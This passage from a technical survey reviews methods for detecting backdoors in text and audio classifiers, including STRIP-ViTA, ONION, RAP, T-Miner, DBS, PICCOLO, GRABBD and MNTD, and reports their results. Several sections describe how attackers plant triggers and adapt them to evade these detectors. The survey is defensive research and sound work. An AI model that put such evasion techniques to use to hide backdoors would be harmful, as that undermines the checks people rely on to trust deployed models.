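Gao and colleagues also tested STRIP-ViTA on recordings of spoken digits, using convolutional networks, not LSTMs. The trigger was a background noise, and the detector altered a recording by adding another recording to it. At an FRR of 3%, the FAR was 3.55% for one network and 5.45% for the other. These figures exclude triggered recordings on which the attack itself failed.

*Backdoor Attacks and Defences on Neural Networks* (Belluomini, 2022) tests STRIP-ViTA on a less conspicuous trigger, a short echo, in a convolutional network that recognises spoken commands. The method did not reliably detect it. An echo of less than a millisecond is inaudible to people. The method probably has trouble because an echo is a relation between a recording and a delayed copy of itself, not a separate sound that survives mixing, and the recording that the detector adds has no echo. This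 explanation would also apply to a recurrent network, but the experiment does not test one.

### ONION: deleting words that do not fit

ONION, by Qi and colleagues, tests a text without running the suspect model at all. It uses a separate language model to look for words that make the text less fluent and deletes them before classification. The measure of fluency is perplexity, which is high when the language model finds the words hard to predict:

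$$p = \exp\left( -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln P(w_i \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1}) \right)$$

As Yang, Xu and colleagues explain in their study of code models, ONION calculates the perplexity $p_0$ of the whole text, deletes each word in turn, and calculates the perplexity $p_i$ of what remains. The suspicion score of word $i$ is

$$f_i = p_0 - p_i$$

Suppose "a cf charming and funny film" has a perplexity of 310. Removing "cf" lowers it to 85, so "cf" scores 225. Removing "funny" raises it to 330, so "funny" scores −20. With a threshold of 0, ONION deletes "cf" and keeps "funny". According to *MSDT* (2022), which proposes a related defence, ONION's threshold lies between −100 and 0. With a lower threshold, ONION deletes more words, including some that help the text read naturally.

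ONION could work in front of an LSTM without any change, because it never uses the classifier, but it requires a lot of computation for such a small network. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) uses the small version of GPT-2 for ONION, as Qi and colleagues did. That model has 117 million parameters, about 40 times as many as the 2.8 million in the IMDB LSTM of Gao and colleagues, and ONION must run it 201 times to check a 200-word review.

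ONION's weakness comes from its language model, so it also applies to LSTMs. Dai and Chen's triggers were fluent sentences, and deleting a word from a fluent sentence usually makes it less fluent, so ONION is likely to leave the whole trigger in place. The scattered words in Gao and colleagues' triggers, which include misspellings such as "comoany", should be much easier to find.

Researchers still use ONION to evaluate new defences and attacks, now on large language models. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (2025) uses it as a baseline with a threshold of 0. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, ONION reduced the success rate of the CBA attack on AG's News to between 26% and 50%, depending on the model. Two other attacks, Sleeper and Paraesthesia, still worked at least 98% of the time. None of these tests involved a recurrent classifier,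 but their results are consistent with the earlier finding that ONION helps only against some kinds of trigger.

### RAP: adding one word

STRIP-ViTA needs dozens of predictions for each input. *RAP* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) needs only two, because the defender prepares a single alteration in advance. The method adds one rare word, such as "mb", to the beginning of a text. The defender has adjusted this word's embedding so that the word moderately lowers the probability of the attacker's likely target class in clean texts. In texts that contain the trigger, the backdoor should keep that probability high.

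The defender prepares the word by changing only its embedding, the vector that represents it at the network's input. All other weights stay the same, so the network behaves as before on texts that do not contain the word. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of the protected class for text $x$, and $p(x + \hat{t})$ the probability after adding the word. For clean texts of that class, the defender minimises the average of

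$$\lambda \left[ c_{low} - \left( p(x) - p(x + \hat{t}) \right) \right]_+ + \left[ \left( p(x) - p(x + \hat{t}) \right) - c_{up} \right]_+$$

The brackets $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ turn negative values into zero, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the first term. The first term penalises a fall in probability smaller than $c_{low}$, and the second penalises a fall larger than $c_{up}$. The upper limit is necessary because a very disruptive word might also sharply lower the probability for inputs that contain the trigger. If the limits are 0.1 and 0.3, a clean review that goes from 0.95 to 0.75 adds nothing to the loss. A triggered review might only go from 0.99 to 0.98. The defender sets a threshold based on the falls in clean texts, and the detector flags an input if its probability falls by less than that threshold.

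An experiment on BERT supports the assumption that the trigger dominates the rest of a text. Yang, Lin and colleagues put a trigger word into texts of 200 random words, and the trojaned model gave the attacker's label 99.6% of the time.

They compared the three detectors on BERT, at an FRR of about 1%. The trigger was either one rare word or one sentence. The ranges cover three sets of reviews and two sets of messages that the model had to classify as offensive or inoffensive.

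| Task | Trigger | STRIP-ViTA, FAR | ONION, FAR | RAP, FAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | One word | 1.1–48.0% | 3.5–7.7% | 0–0.5% |
| Reviews | Sentence | 1.4–31.0% | 99.2–100% | 0–1.4% |
| Offensive messages | One word | 10.8–87.9% | 27.2–55.9% | 0–9.7% |
| Offensive messages | Sentence | 29.9–82.8% | 93.6–98.7% | 0–0.1% |

STRIP-ViTA did much worse here than in its own tests. Yang, Lin and colleagues attribute this to the problem explained above, that they inserted only one trigger word and the replacement step often removes it. ONION struggles with offensive messages because insults are often rare words, so it deletes them along with the trigger. The message then looks inoffensive, which is the label the attacker wanted.

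RAP would need some adaptation for an LSTM. It puts its added word at the beginning of the text because the program may cut off the end of a long one. In a forward-only LSTM, the effect of the first word may fade before the end of a 200-word review, and the defender would struggle to make it strong enough. Putting the word at the end would work better, provided the defender makes sure that the program does not cut it off. The fading is less of a problem in a bidirectional LSTM, because its backward half reads the first word last.

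RAP also requires that the defender be able to change the model's embeddings, whereas STRIP-ViTA only requires the ability to query the model. RAP protects one class at a time. In a spam filter, the class to protect is ordinary mail, since an attacker wants spam to be classified that way, but a classifier of consumer complaints would need a separate word for each of its ten classes.

Yang, Lin and colleagues note that an attacker could adapt to RAP by training the model so that added words affect its predictions on clean texts less. If the probabilities for clean texts no longer fall more than those for triggered texts, the difference that RAP measures disappears.

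### BDMMT: altering the model instead of the input

In *BDMMT*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2023) slightly damage the network at random instead of altering the input. They expect this to shift the prediction for a clean text, which depends on many units. A triggered text depends mainly on the few units that carry the backdoor, so its prediction should stay the same if the damage misses them.

The defender first retrains the suspect model to contain a backdoor with a trigger of the defender's own. They do this three times, with triggers made of altered characters, of words and of sentences. From each retrained model $m$ they then produce 100 damaged copies, called mutants, by switching units, blocking them or reversing the sign of their output. For a text $x$ and a mutant $m'_j$, the method records how far the predicted probability changes:

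$$d_j(x) = \left| P(x, m) - P(x, m'_j) \right|$$

The 100 changes form a vector. A small neural network learns to tell the vectors of clean texts from those of texts with the defender's triggers. The defender then runs this network on live inputs, hoping that the attacker's trigger leaves a similar pattern. If any of the three retrained models gives a suspicious vector, BDMMT flags the input.

Wei and colleagues tested only BERT, with three attacks designed to be hard to notice. The first replaced letters with lookalike characters, the second used an ordinary sentence containing three particular words, and the third used sentences written by an LSTM language model. The ranges cover IMDB, Yelp reviews and AG's News.

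| Detector | Look-alike characters, FAR / FRR | Three words together, FAR / FRR | Generated sentences, FAR / FRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP-ViTA | 9–68% / 5% | 94–95% / 5% | 86–98% / 5% |
| ONION | 15–21% / 11–68% | 5–24% / 19–38% | 9–41% / 57–88% |
| RAP | 0–100% / 5% | 94–95% / 5–6% | 95–97% / 5% |
| BDMMT | 0% / 2–18% | 7–11% / 4–10% | 0–3% / 2–7% |

A detector that flagged 5% of all inputs at random would have a FAR of 95%, so STRIP-ViTA and RAP did no better than chance against the three-word trigger. The calculation above predicts STRIP-ViTA's failure, because only 2.7% of copies would keep all three words at a replacement rate of 70%. This cannot explain RAP's failure, since RAP leaves the whole text in place. RAP had excellent results in its developers' tests, so its failure here shows the risk of relying on experiments with one family of attacks.

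The same caution applies to BDMMT, because the defender's triggers in these experiments closely resembled the attacker's. For example, both sides used sentences from the same kind of language model with different settings, and both hid three chosen words in a natural sentence. BDMMT also did worse on some writing-style triggers, which it had learned to detect from a different style. Wei and colleagues chose the kind of damage by comparing results on IMDB, so the results on Yelp and AG's News are the fairer test.

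BDMMT would need fewer computing resources on an LSTM, because 300 mutants of a network with a few million weights fit easily on one computer. But the defender would have to make smaller changes to each mutant, because an LSTM applies the same weights at every word. An error in one recurrent weight acts 200 times in a 200-word review and may ruin the prediction for clean and triggered texts alike.

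### MDTD: the distance to the decision boundary

The experiments with RAP and BDMMT all used BERT. *MDTD* (Rajabi, Niu and colleagues, 2023) tested a detector on images, graphs and audio, with an LSTM as the audio classifier. The detector measures how much noise it takes to change the network's answer. Because a trigger makes the network very confident, a triggered input should lie further than a clean one from the decision boundary (the border between inputs that get different labels) and need more noise to cross it.

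Calculating the exact distance takes too long, so MDTD estimates it with methods developed for attacks on ordinary networks. If the defender can see the weights, they use the gradient to find the direction in which the label changes soonest. Otherwise, they can query the model repeatedly and observe its labels, although Rajabi and colleagues tested this second option only on images. They estimate the distance $\delta$ for a set of clean inputs, calculate the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and flag a new input if

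$$|\delta - \mu| > \alpha \sigma$$

If the clean distances follow a normal distribution, $\alpha = 1.44$ gives an FRR of 15%. The rule also flags inputs that are unusually close to the boundary, although the theory predicts that triggered inputs are far from it. A rule that flagged only large distances could use $\alpha = 1.04$ for the same FRR and would catch more triggered inputs.

Rajabi and colleagues trained LSTMs to recognise ten spoken commands, such as "left" and "stop". One trigger replaced a short part of the recording with noise, and the other mixed quieter noise into it. Both attacks succeeded more than 99.9% of the time, and the networks classified 93% to 94% of clean recordings correctly. Rajabi and colleagues used 500 clean recordings to set the threshold for a false rejection rate (FRR) of 15%. On 500 new clean recordings, the FRR was 20.4% to 22.4%.

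They report the detection results as a score that combines the share of triggered inputs caught (TPR) with the share of clean inputs passed (TNR):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{TPR} \cdot \text{TNR}}{\text{TPR} + \text{TNR}}$$

The score was 0.80 or 0.81 in every case, which means that MDTD caught about 82% of the triggered recordings. A voice interface that rejects one legitimate command in five would probably be unusable, though Rajabi and colleagues call this false alarm rate low. If one command in 10,000 contained the trigger, MDTD would raise about 2,500 false alarms for each attack it caught.

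An adaptive attacker can make these results worse. Rajabi and colleagues simulated an attacker who adds a little noise to clean recordings during training, so that clean inputs also move away from the boundary. For the trigger that replaces part of the recording, the score fell from 0.80 to 0.69, while accuracy stayed at 94.7% and the attack still worked 99.8% of the time. For the quieter trigger, the score did not fall, and the attack became slightly less reliable. On images, the strongest version of this attack reduced the network's accuracy to below 50%, so a user would have noticed it. Rajabi and colleagues suggest that the LSTM kept its accuracy because recordings vary so much in length and loudness that a little noise hardly affects training.

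The MDTD paper leaves text models as an open problem. For an LSTM classifier, a defender could try measuring the distance from an input to the decision boundary in the space of word vectors. The boundary point reached would usually not correspond to any word, which is an obstacle for trigger reconstruction but not for MDTD, because MDTD needs only the distance.

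## Reconstructing the trigger from a finished model

Trigger reconstruction searches a finished model for the trigger before deployment, whereas run-time detectors such as STRIP-ViTA and RAP can catch a trigger only after the attacker has used it. Neural Cleanse reconstructs image triggers, but its gradual adjustments don't work on words. T-Miner avoids this problem by training a second network to write candidate triggers. Three methods that followed in 2022 do use gradients. PICCOLO and DBS blend words into mixtures, and GRABBD uses the gradient only to rank possible replacements.

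### T-Miner: a network that writes candidate triggers

Azizi, Tahmid and colleagues (2021), in *T-Miner*, designed a scanner that needs the model's weights and vocabulary but no training data, and not even clean examples. Suppose the defender wants to know whether some trigger turns negative reviews positive. T-Miner works as follows:

1. Draw words at random from the classifier's vocabulary to make 100,000 nonsense sentences of 15 words. Train a generator to reproduce them. The generator is an encoder–decoder with one GRU layer in each half.
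2. Let the classifier label 5,000 nonsense sentences. Connect the generator to the classifier and train it to rewrite negative sentences so that the classifier calls them positive.
3. Give the generator 1,000 negative nonsense sentences and collect the words it adds to each. Every set of added words is a candidate trigger.
4. Insert each candidate at a random position in 200 negative nonsense sentences. Discard it unless at least 60% of them become positive.
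5. Check whether the classifier represents any remaining candidate very differently from ordinary positive phrases. If so, flag the model.

Nonsense text works for reconstructing a trigger because a trigger should override whatever surrounds it. For one film-review model, the generator replaced "wishywashy crippled all redundant" with "analytical screenplay all accurate", and the added words included part of the trigger.

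The second step combines three losses:

$$L = \lambda_R L_R + \lambda_C L_C + \lambda_{div} L_{div}$$

The reconstruction loss $L_R$ penalises changes to the sentence. Without it, the generator could write a new sentence full of praise. The classification loss $L_C$ is low when the classifier assigns the output to the target class. The decoder passes on a probability for every word in the vocabulary, instead of one chosen word, so that the classifier's gradient can reach the generator.

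These two losses would allow a different change for every sentence, whereas a trigger is the same change each time. The diversity loss $L_{div}$ therefore measures the entropy of the added words across a batch. The entropy is 0 if the generator adds "screenplay" to all four sentences in a batch, and 2 bits if it adds a different word to each. (The paper's pseudocode omits the minus sign in the entropy formula, so a literal implementation would reward variety.) The weights of the three losses are 1, 0.5 and 0.03. Although the diversity loss has the smallest weight, T-Miner missed 16 of 50 trojaned models when Azizi and colleagues removed it, and in seven of those the generator never produced a trigger word.

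The simplest approach to the third step is a greedy search, which takes the most probable word at each position. One wrong word can then cause errors in the words after it. Top-K search adds variants of each candidate by replacing one word at a time with each of the five most probable alternatives at that position, so a two-word candidate yields ten more.

### Why the outlier test is needed

Clean classifiers also have phrases that change most of their predictions. In one clean restaurant-review classifier, "delicious wonderful perfect" causes most negative texts to be classified as positive. With only the 60% filter, T-Miner would flag many clean models.

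The last step assumes that a planted trigger affects the network's internal representation differently from a phrase that is merely very positive. T-Miner generates 1,000 random phrases that the classifier also labels positive and compares their last-layer vectors with those of the candidates. The idea comes from activation clustering, which compares training examples in a similar way.

For the Yelp restaurant reviews, each vector has 6,400 numbers. The last LSTM layer has 128 units and the reviews have up to 50 words, so the vector probably contains the layer's state after every word (50 × 128), not only the final state. Principal component analysis (PCA) reduces each vector to the few directions that account for 95% of the variation, between two and five for Yelp. The DBSCAN algorithm then groups points that have enough close neighbours and treats isolated points as outliers. The method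 flags the model if it finds at least one outlier.

### Error counts on 480 models

Azizi and colleagues tested T-Miner on five tasks with 240 trojaned and 240 clean classifiers, 400 of them recurrent. The triggers were one to four words long, with equal numbers of each length. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time on average. In the table, "missed" means trojaned models that T-Miner labeled clean, and "false alarms" means clean models that it flagged.

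| Task | Network | Trojaned / clean | Greedy: missed | Greedy: false alarms | Top-K: missed | Top-K: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews (Yelp) | LSTM | 40 / 40 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Hate speech | LSTM | 40 / 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Film reviews | LSTM | 40 / 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AG's News | Bidirectional LSTM | 80 / 80 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fake news (Fakeddit) | Transformer | 40 / 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

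The paper's headline accuracy for top-K search is 98.75%, but three errors in 480 models give 99.4%. The 98.75% figure is the share of clean models that T-Miner passed, 237 out of 240. For greedy search the paper reports 87.5%, but 29 errors in 480 give 94.0%. Both headline figures understate the method's accuracy, and top-K search improves it by about 5 percentage points instead of 11.

Top-K search helps most on AG's News. All 19 models that greedy search missed had a trigger that made them classify world news as sports. The generator produced the obvious sports words "nba", "nascar" and "stadium", but these did not change enough predictions to pass the filter.

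T-Miner rarely recovers the whole trigger when it is longer than one word. Out of 60 triggers of each length, it recovered all of the one-word triggers, 16 of the two-word triggers, two of the three-word triggers and none of the four-word triggers. It still flagged every model, because part of a trigger combined with other words can be enough to change predictions. For the trigger "white stuffed meatballs", it found only "stuffed", but the candidate "goto stuffed wonderful" changed 98% of predictions and was an outlier. The method is therefore more reliable for rejecting a model than for supplying a phrase to filter inputs.

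All three false alarms with top-K search came from phrases of praise such as "delicious gem phenomenal". The word "delicious" appears in a fifth of the positive training reviews, so the classifier learned to link it to the positive label almost as strongly as it would from poisoned data. False alarms were a more serious problem with spam filters trained on the Enron e-mail collection, where T-Miner flagged all 40 trojaned filters but also 16 of 40 clean ones. Azizi and colleagues call this a side benefit because it exposes filters that small random changes easily fool. That may be useful to know, but a defender looking for trojans would wrongly reject two in five clean filters.

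Scanning a model for one pair of classes takes about 14 minutes, after 57 minutes of pre-training that the defender does once for each vocabulary. On AG's News, Azizi and colleagues evaluated two pairs, each with its own set of models. A defender who doesn't know what the attacker wants would have to try up to 12 ordered pairs, which takes about three hours and gives more opportunities for false alarms.

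### Attackers who know about T-Miner

Azizi and colleagues also built trojaned models designed to escape their method. The table gives the results with top-K search.

| Attacker's approach | Trojaned models | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Scatter the words of the trigger through the text | 50 | 0 |
| Build the trigger from very common words | 150 | 25 |
| Penalise unusual internal representations of the trigger during training | 30 | 0 |
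| Plant ten triggers in one model | 50 | 0 |
| Make the trigger work on only one of the other classes | 40 | 0 |
| Make the attack succeed less than 60% of the time | 150 | 16 |

Building the trigger from common words is the most effective way to evade T-Miner. These words already occur in many clean texts with both labels, so the classifier's feedback does little to steer the generator toward them. T-Miner caught 125 of 150 such models, but in 63 of those it flagged a phrase with no trigger words, so it found part of the trigger in only 62. However, the attack required a poisoning rate of 25% and did not work well with one-word triggers. Azizi and colleagues suggest countering it by running the outlier test directly on the most common 5% of words. In the three tasks where T-Miner had missed models, this always produced an outlier, while 40 clean models produced none.

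The penalty during training moved the trigger's representation in among those of ordinary phrases, as the attacker intended. But T-Miner then found other combinations that included trigger words and were still outliers. An attacker could run T-Miner again, add the new combinations to the penalty and retrain, but the experiment does not show whether repeating this would eventually evade detection.

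The weak attacks that T-Miner missed were all on hate speech. Azizi and colleagues are not worried by these attacks because the attacker has to accept a lower success rate. But a trigger that gets half of hateful posts past a filter would still be useful to someone who can post many times.

### Searching through mixtures of words

The gradient-based methods search for the trigger directly. Because the network reads embeddings and not the words themselves, a defender can feed it a weighted mixture of all the embeddings in the vocabulary:

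$$v = \sum_j \alpha_j e_j, \qquad \alpha_j \geq 0, \qquad \sum_j \alpha_j = 1$$

Here $e_j$ is the embedding of word $j$ and $\alpha_j$ is its weight. The weights are continuous, so the defender can insert a few of these mixtures into clean texts and use the gradient to adjust the weights until the model assigns the texts to the target class. If one weight reaches 1 and the others 0, the mixture is the embedding of a real word.

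The search usually stops well before that point. A mixture containing a small amount of each of thousands of words can change every prediction, even though no real text could produce it. Training never determined how the network should respond to such inputs, so clean models also have mixtures that change every prediction.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, deal with this by gradually forcing the mixture towards a single word. Their method, DBS, calculates the weights from adjustable scores $w_j$ with a temperature $\lambda$:

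$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(w_j / \lambda)}{\sum_k \exp(w_k / \lambda)}$$

Take three words with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 2, their weights are 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. At 0.2, the first word has a weight of 0.993. A low temperature thus produces real words, but starting with one makes the search stop at the first word that works moderately well. DBS begins with a high temperature and checks its progress at regular intervals:

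1. If the loss is small, halve the temperature.
2. If the loss is too large, multiply the temperature by five, up to a maximum of 2, and add random noise to the scores.
3. Continue for 200 rounds and keep the best trigger that consists of real words.

The second rule works because the defender knows that a real trigger changes nearly every prediction. A word with a large loss therefore can't be the trigger, and the search should back up. In a test on 40 sentiment models, DBS had a precision of 100% and a recall of 95%. With a fixed temperature, precision fell to 56% because the search found impossible mixtures in clean models. Without backing up, recall fell to 80%.

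DBS searches for up to ten trigger words at once, using 20 clean texts per class, and flags the model if the lowest loss for any label is below a threshold. For sentiment models, it also uses a second model, known to be clean, to check that the words it finds are neutral. This should prevent false alarms about phrases like "delicious wonderful perfect". Shen and colleagues could take the second model from a large collection of labelled models, but a defender may not have a trusted model for the same task, and one who does might prefer to use it instead of the suspect model.

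### PICCOLO: recognising a model from part of its trigger

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2022) also optimise word mixtures in *PICCOLO*, but they don't expect to recover a long trigger. One model in their tests had the trigger "discern knew regardlessly commentator ceaseless judgements belief". It took three of the words together to activate the backdoor reliably, and one of those, "commentator", ranked only 330th among the words the search suggested. Trying every set of three from the top 330 would mean testing 5.9 million combinations, even ignoring word order.

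PICCOLO therefore asks whether the model pays suspicious attention to any one of the likely trigger words. For each word, it inserts the word into half of a set of ordinary sentences. It then trains a linear classifier to tell, from the network's summary vector for the whole sentence, whether the word is present. The weights $\theta$ of this classifier show which elements of the vector register the word. Separately, PICCOLO measures how far each element can push the prediction towards the target label, which gives a second vector $I$. The score is their dot product:

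$$d = \theta \cdot I$$

Suppose the summary vector has two elements and $I$ = (5, 0.2), so only the first element matters for the target label. A word with $\theta$ = (0.9, 0.1) scores 4.52, and a word with $\theta$ = (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.68. The network responds to both words, but only the first word affects its choice of label. PICCOLO flags the model if a word scores higher than any word does in clean models.

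PICCOLO's other main feature handles rare words, which BERT splits into pieces, so "immensity" becomes "im", "men" and "sity". An earlier method that searched for each piece separately found "im", "van" and "duty". PICCOLO searches over 7,000 whole words and changes all the pieces of a word together, which raised its accuracy on one set of models from 81.9% to 90.7%. Many LSTMs have a vocabulary of whole words and would not need this step. The word score should carry over to LSTMs more directly, with the final hidden state as the summary vector.

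### GRABBD: swapping whole words

Guo, Wang and Cohn (2022), in *Detecting Backdoors in Deep Text Classifiers*, avoid mixtures altogether. Their method, GRABBD, puts one or two random words at the beginning of clean texts and calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to each word's embedding. It then estimates how much every other word in the vocabulary would help:

$$\text{score}_j = -\, e_j \cdot \nabla_t L$$

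where $\nabla_t L$ is the gradient at the current trigger word. This takes one multiplication for the whole vocabulary. The estimate is rough, so GRABBD tries the highest-scoring words and keeps the one that actually lowers the loss most. It repeats the search from new starting points, each time excluding the candidates it has already tried, and does this for every label.

To decide whether a model is trojaned, Guo and colleagues compare the ten best triggers for the suspected target label with the ten best for the other labels. They add the difference between the median success rates, $\Delta$, to the success rate of the best trigger overall:

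$$\text{gap} = \Delta + \text{ASR}_{\text{top}}$$

If the medians are 95% and 30% and the best trigger works every time, the gap is 1.65. GRABBD flags models with a gap above 1. Comparing labels accounts for models that are easy to fool in general, but it fails when a clean model is much easier to push toward one label than the other.

The experiments covered convolutional networks, two-layer bidirectional LSTMs and BERT, with "additionally" and "james bond" as the main triggers. Guo and colleagues report a recall of 0.981 and a precision of 0.946 on 53 trojaned and 11 clean models, which means GRABBD caught 52 of the trojaned models and wrongly flagged three clean ones. The one it missed was a BERT model, so it caught all 15 trojaned LSTMs listed in the paper's tables.

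Three of the 11 clean models were wrongly flagged, a high rate that had little effect on precision because so few of the models tested were clean. If half of the models had been clean, the same error rates would give a precision of about 78%. The false alarms came from classifiers of offensive tweets. Adding two insults makes almost any tweet offensive, but no two words reliably make an offensive tweet harmless. Guo and colleagues recommend that a person read the top ten triggers, which would probably settle such cases quickly.

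GRABBD does much worse when the trigger is a whole sentence. Guo and colleagues tried three triggers of the kind Dai and Chen used, such as "I watched this movie last weekend", on the three kinds of network. All nine attacks succeeded every time, but GRABBD detected only three of them. It detected the "weekend" trigger in the LSTM by finding "unwatchable weekend", which combines one trigger word with one negative word. It missed a longer version ending in "at the best cinema nearby" in all three networks. GRABBD searches for at most two words, because longer phrases increasingly change the meaning of the text and cause false alarms. BKI does not have this difficulty with sentences, but it requires the poisoned training data.

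Unlike BERT, the LSTM and the convolutional network also learned to respond to a trigger only at a particular position when the attacker always placed it there in the poisoned texts. GRABBD inserts its candidate triggers at the beginning of the text, so it would presumably miss one that works only as the sixth word. The defender could repeat the search at other positions, but the computation would grow in proportion to the number of positions tried. Guo and colleagues regard such attacks as impractical if the attacker does not control the input at test time, but an attacker who writes the review or e-mail does.

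### The TrojAI text rounds

T-Miner and GRABBD were tested mainly on models that their own developers had trained. The US intelligence research agency IARPA set up a more demanding test with its TrojAI programme, which it announced in 2019 and started in 2020. NIST ran the programme's public leaderboard. Research teams submitted detectors, and the organisers ran them on models without telling the teams which ones contained trojans. The first four rounds used image models. Rounds 5 and 6 used models that classify sentiment, round 7 used models that recognise names of people and places, and round 8 used models that answer questions.

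The sentiment rounds matter most for recurrent networks, because many of the classifiers were LSTMs or GRUs. These classifiers took an embedding for each piece of text from a language model such as BERT or GPT-2, instead of learning their own word vectors. The triggers could be characters, words or phrases, and some worked only in one half of the text or on texts from one class.

T-Miner performed at chance level when Shen and colleagues ran it on 248 models from round 6, half of them trojaned. It classified 50.0% of the training models and 52.0% of the test models correctly. DBS reached 95.8% and 95.4% on the full sets, and took about 200 seconds per model, compared with 3,075 for T-Miner. On the test sets of rounds 7 and 8, DBS classified 91.6% and 90.5% of models correctly.

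Liu and colleagues tested PICCOLO on 3,839 models with seven structures, two of which used an LSTM or GRU. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. PICCOLO scored about 0.9 and T-Miner 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. Both scores cover recurrent and other classifiers together. T-Miner did particularly poorly on models whose triggers the language model splits into pieces. It failed to produce the trigger for 283 of 326 of these models in round 5 and for 79 of 90 in round 6. PICCOLO detected 220 of those 283 models and 68 of those 79.

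T-Miner made only three errors in 480 models, but a year later it did no better than chance. Liu and colleagues argue that a generator can learn to write complex triggers only if its training data covers them, which random sentences don't. The embeddings probably also contributed. T-Miner's own tests used LSTMs with whole-word vocabularies and learned 100-dimensional embeddings, while BERT's embeddings have 768 dimensions. The one Transformer in those tests was tiny, with 32-dimensional embeddings, so T-Miner's success on it showed little about large language models. The comparisons are therefore weak evidence against using T-Miner on an ordinary LSTM with its own vocabulary, but strong evidence against using it on an LSTM that takes its embeddings from BERT. The same research group developed PICCOLO and DBS and ran both comparisons, so an independent test would still be useful.

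PICCOLO ranked first in rounds 6 and 7, and Liu and colleagues say it was the only entry to reach the target in all of rounds 5 to 7. They also point out that round 5 was flawed because many triggers appeared in both the training and test models. A detector, including one trained to classify whole models as clean or trojaned, could therefore do well by learning those particular triggers.

Shen and colleagues also tested DBS against attacks designed to make reconstruction harder. One of these attacks trains the model to respond only to the complete trigger, a strategy that also threatens InterRNN and STRIP-ViTA. DBS classified 87.5% of 40 models correctly, but only when the loss threshold was raised to 1 from the 0.3 that suited two other attacks. A defender who didn't expect this attack would have no reason to choose the higher threshold.

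In another test, the attacker trained the model to be less certain about triggered texts, so that even the true trigger would not have a very small loss. On sentiment models, a moderate version reduced detection accuracy from 95% to 85% and attack success from 99% to 85%. A stronger version reduced detection accuracy to 65% and attack success to 53%. The attacker can escape DBS this way only by making the attack much less successful.

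Shen and colleagues describe the models in these attacks only as Transformers, and they give no separate DBS results for recurrent classifiers. The method doesn't require a Transformer, since an LSTM also takes embeddings as input and has gradients. But the position of the inserted words may matter more in an LSTM. If the LSTM is forward-only, inserting the candidates near the end of the text should make the search easier, for the same reason as with RAP's added word.

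### After the competition

More recent results on language models are less encouraging. In *LMSanitator* (2023), PICCOLO hardly converged on backdoors that the attacker plants in a pre-trained language model before anyone has chosen a task for it. This failure is relevant to recurrent networks because an LSTM classifier that takes its embeddings from such a model could inherit the backdoor. *CSO-LLM* (2026) compares a new reconstruction method with PICCOLO on Qwen3 and Flan-T5. In its supplementary tests, PICCOLO recovered at most 6 of 30 triggers in any setting, and often none.

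*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, January 2026), IARPA's closing report on the programme, calls trigger reconstruction "arguably the most successful approach" in the competitive rounds, especially as the models became larger. Analysing the weights was faster and worked best on small models for which the defender had reference models to compare. Members of the competing teams, including the group behind PICCOLO and DBS, helped to write the report, though the ranking is based on tests that the organisers ran.

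Reese and colleagues also give a general explanation for the false alarms about restaurant reviews, spam and offensive tweets. Models often learn shortcuts from ordinary training data, and an attacker can exploit these "natural trojans" like a planted trigger. A scanner that finds one has found a real weakness, but the defender still can't tell whether anyone planted it. Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible for large language models, because the possible inputs are too numerous and a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation. An LSTM classifier with a vocabulary of 20,000 words and a handful of labels leaves far less to search, and scanning one for short fixed phrases remains practical.

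## Training a classifier to recognise trojaned models

*Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduces meta neural trojan detection (MNTD), which trains thousands of small models, half of them trojaned, and uses them to teach another network to tell trojaned models from clean ones. MNTD does most of its computation in advance, so checking a suspect model takes a few milliseconds, whereas trigger reconstruction starts a new search for each one. The defender doesn't have to find the trigger, but the suspect model has to resemble the models in the training set.

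### Shadow models and queries

MNTD works as follows:

1. Train 2,048 clean and 2,048 trojaned models on the suspect model's task. These are called shadow models.
2. Give each shadow model the same ten inputs, called queries, and join its output probabilities into one vector. With ten classes, the vector has 100 numbers.
3. Train a small two-layer network, the meta-classifier, to tell from this vector whether a shadow model is trojaned.
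4. Give the ten queries to the suspect model and let the meta-classifier score its answers.

Random queries reveal little, because a trojaned model behaves normally on most inputs. MNTD therefore adjusts the queries $x_1, \ldots, x_k$ together with the meta-classifier's weights $\theta$:

$$\min_{x_1, \ldots, x_k,\, \theta} \; \sum_i L\big( \text{META}([f_i(x_1), \ldots, f_i(x_k)]; \theta),\, b_i \big)$$

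Here $f_i$ is a shadow model, $b_i$ is 1 if it is trojaned and 0 if not, and $L$ is the classification loss. The defender has the weights of each shadow model, and so can backpropagate the loss through it to tune the queries. For the suspect model, the defender needs only the output probabilities on the finished queries. Without query tuning, detection scores fell by up to 30%.

The shadow models can be much less accurate than the suspect model. In the experiments, the defender had 2% of the training data and the attacker had 50%, or about 600 and 15,000 recordings for spoken commands. The defender's clean speech models were 66% accurate, compared with 83% for the suspect models.

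### Jumbo learning

The defender doesn't know the attacker's trigger, so the trojaned shadow models have to cover many possibilities. Jumbo learning gives each one a random trigger, a random target class and a random share of poisoned data between 5% and 50%. One formula describes all the triggers:

$$x' = (1 - m) \odot x + m \odot \big( (1 - \alpha)\, t + \alpha x \big)$$

The mask $m$ is 1 where the trigger covers the input $x$ and 0 elsewhere, $t$ is the trigger's content, and $\alpha$ is its transparency. At $\alpha = 0$ the trigger replaces the input it covers. At $\alpha = 0.9$ it is a faint background, so a trigger value of 0.1 only lowers a recording's value from 0.3 to 0.28. In one draw out of five the trigger covers the whole input. Otherwise it lasts between 0.05 and 0.2 seconds in a recording. In a film review, the trigger is one or two random words at a random place.

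### Queries for text

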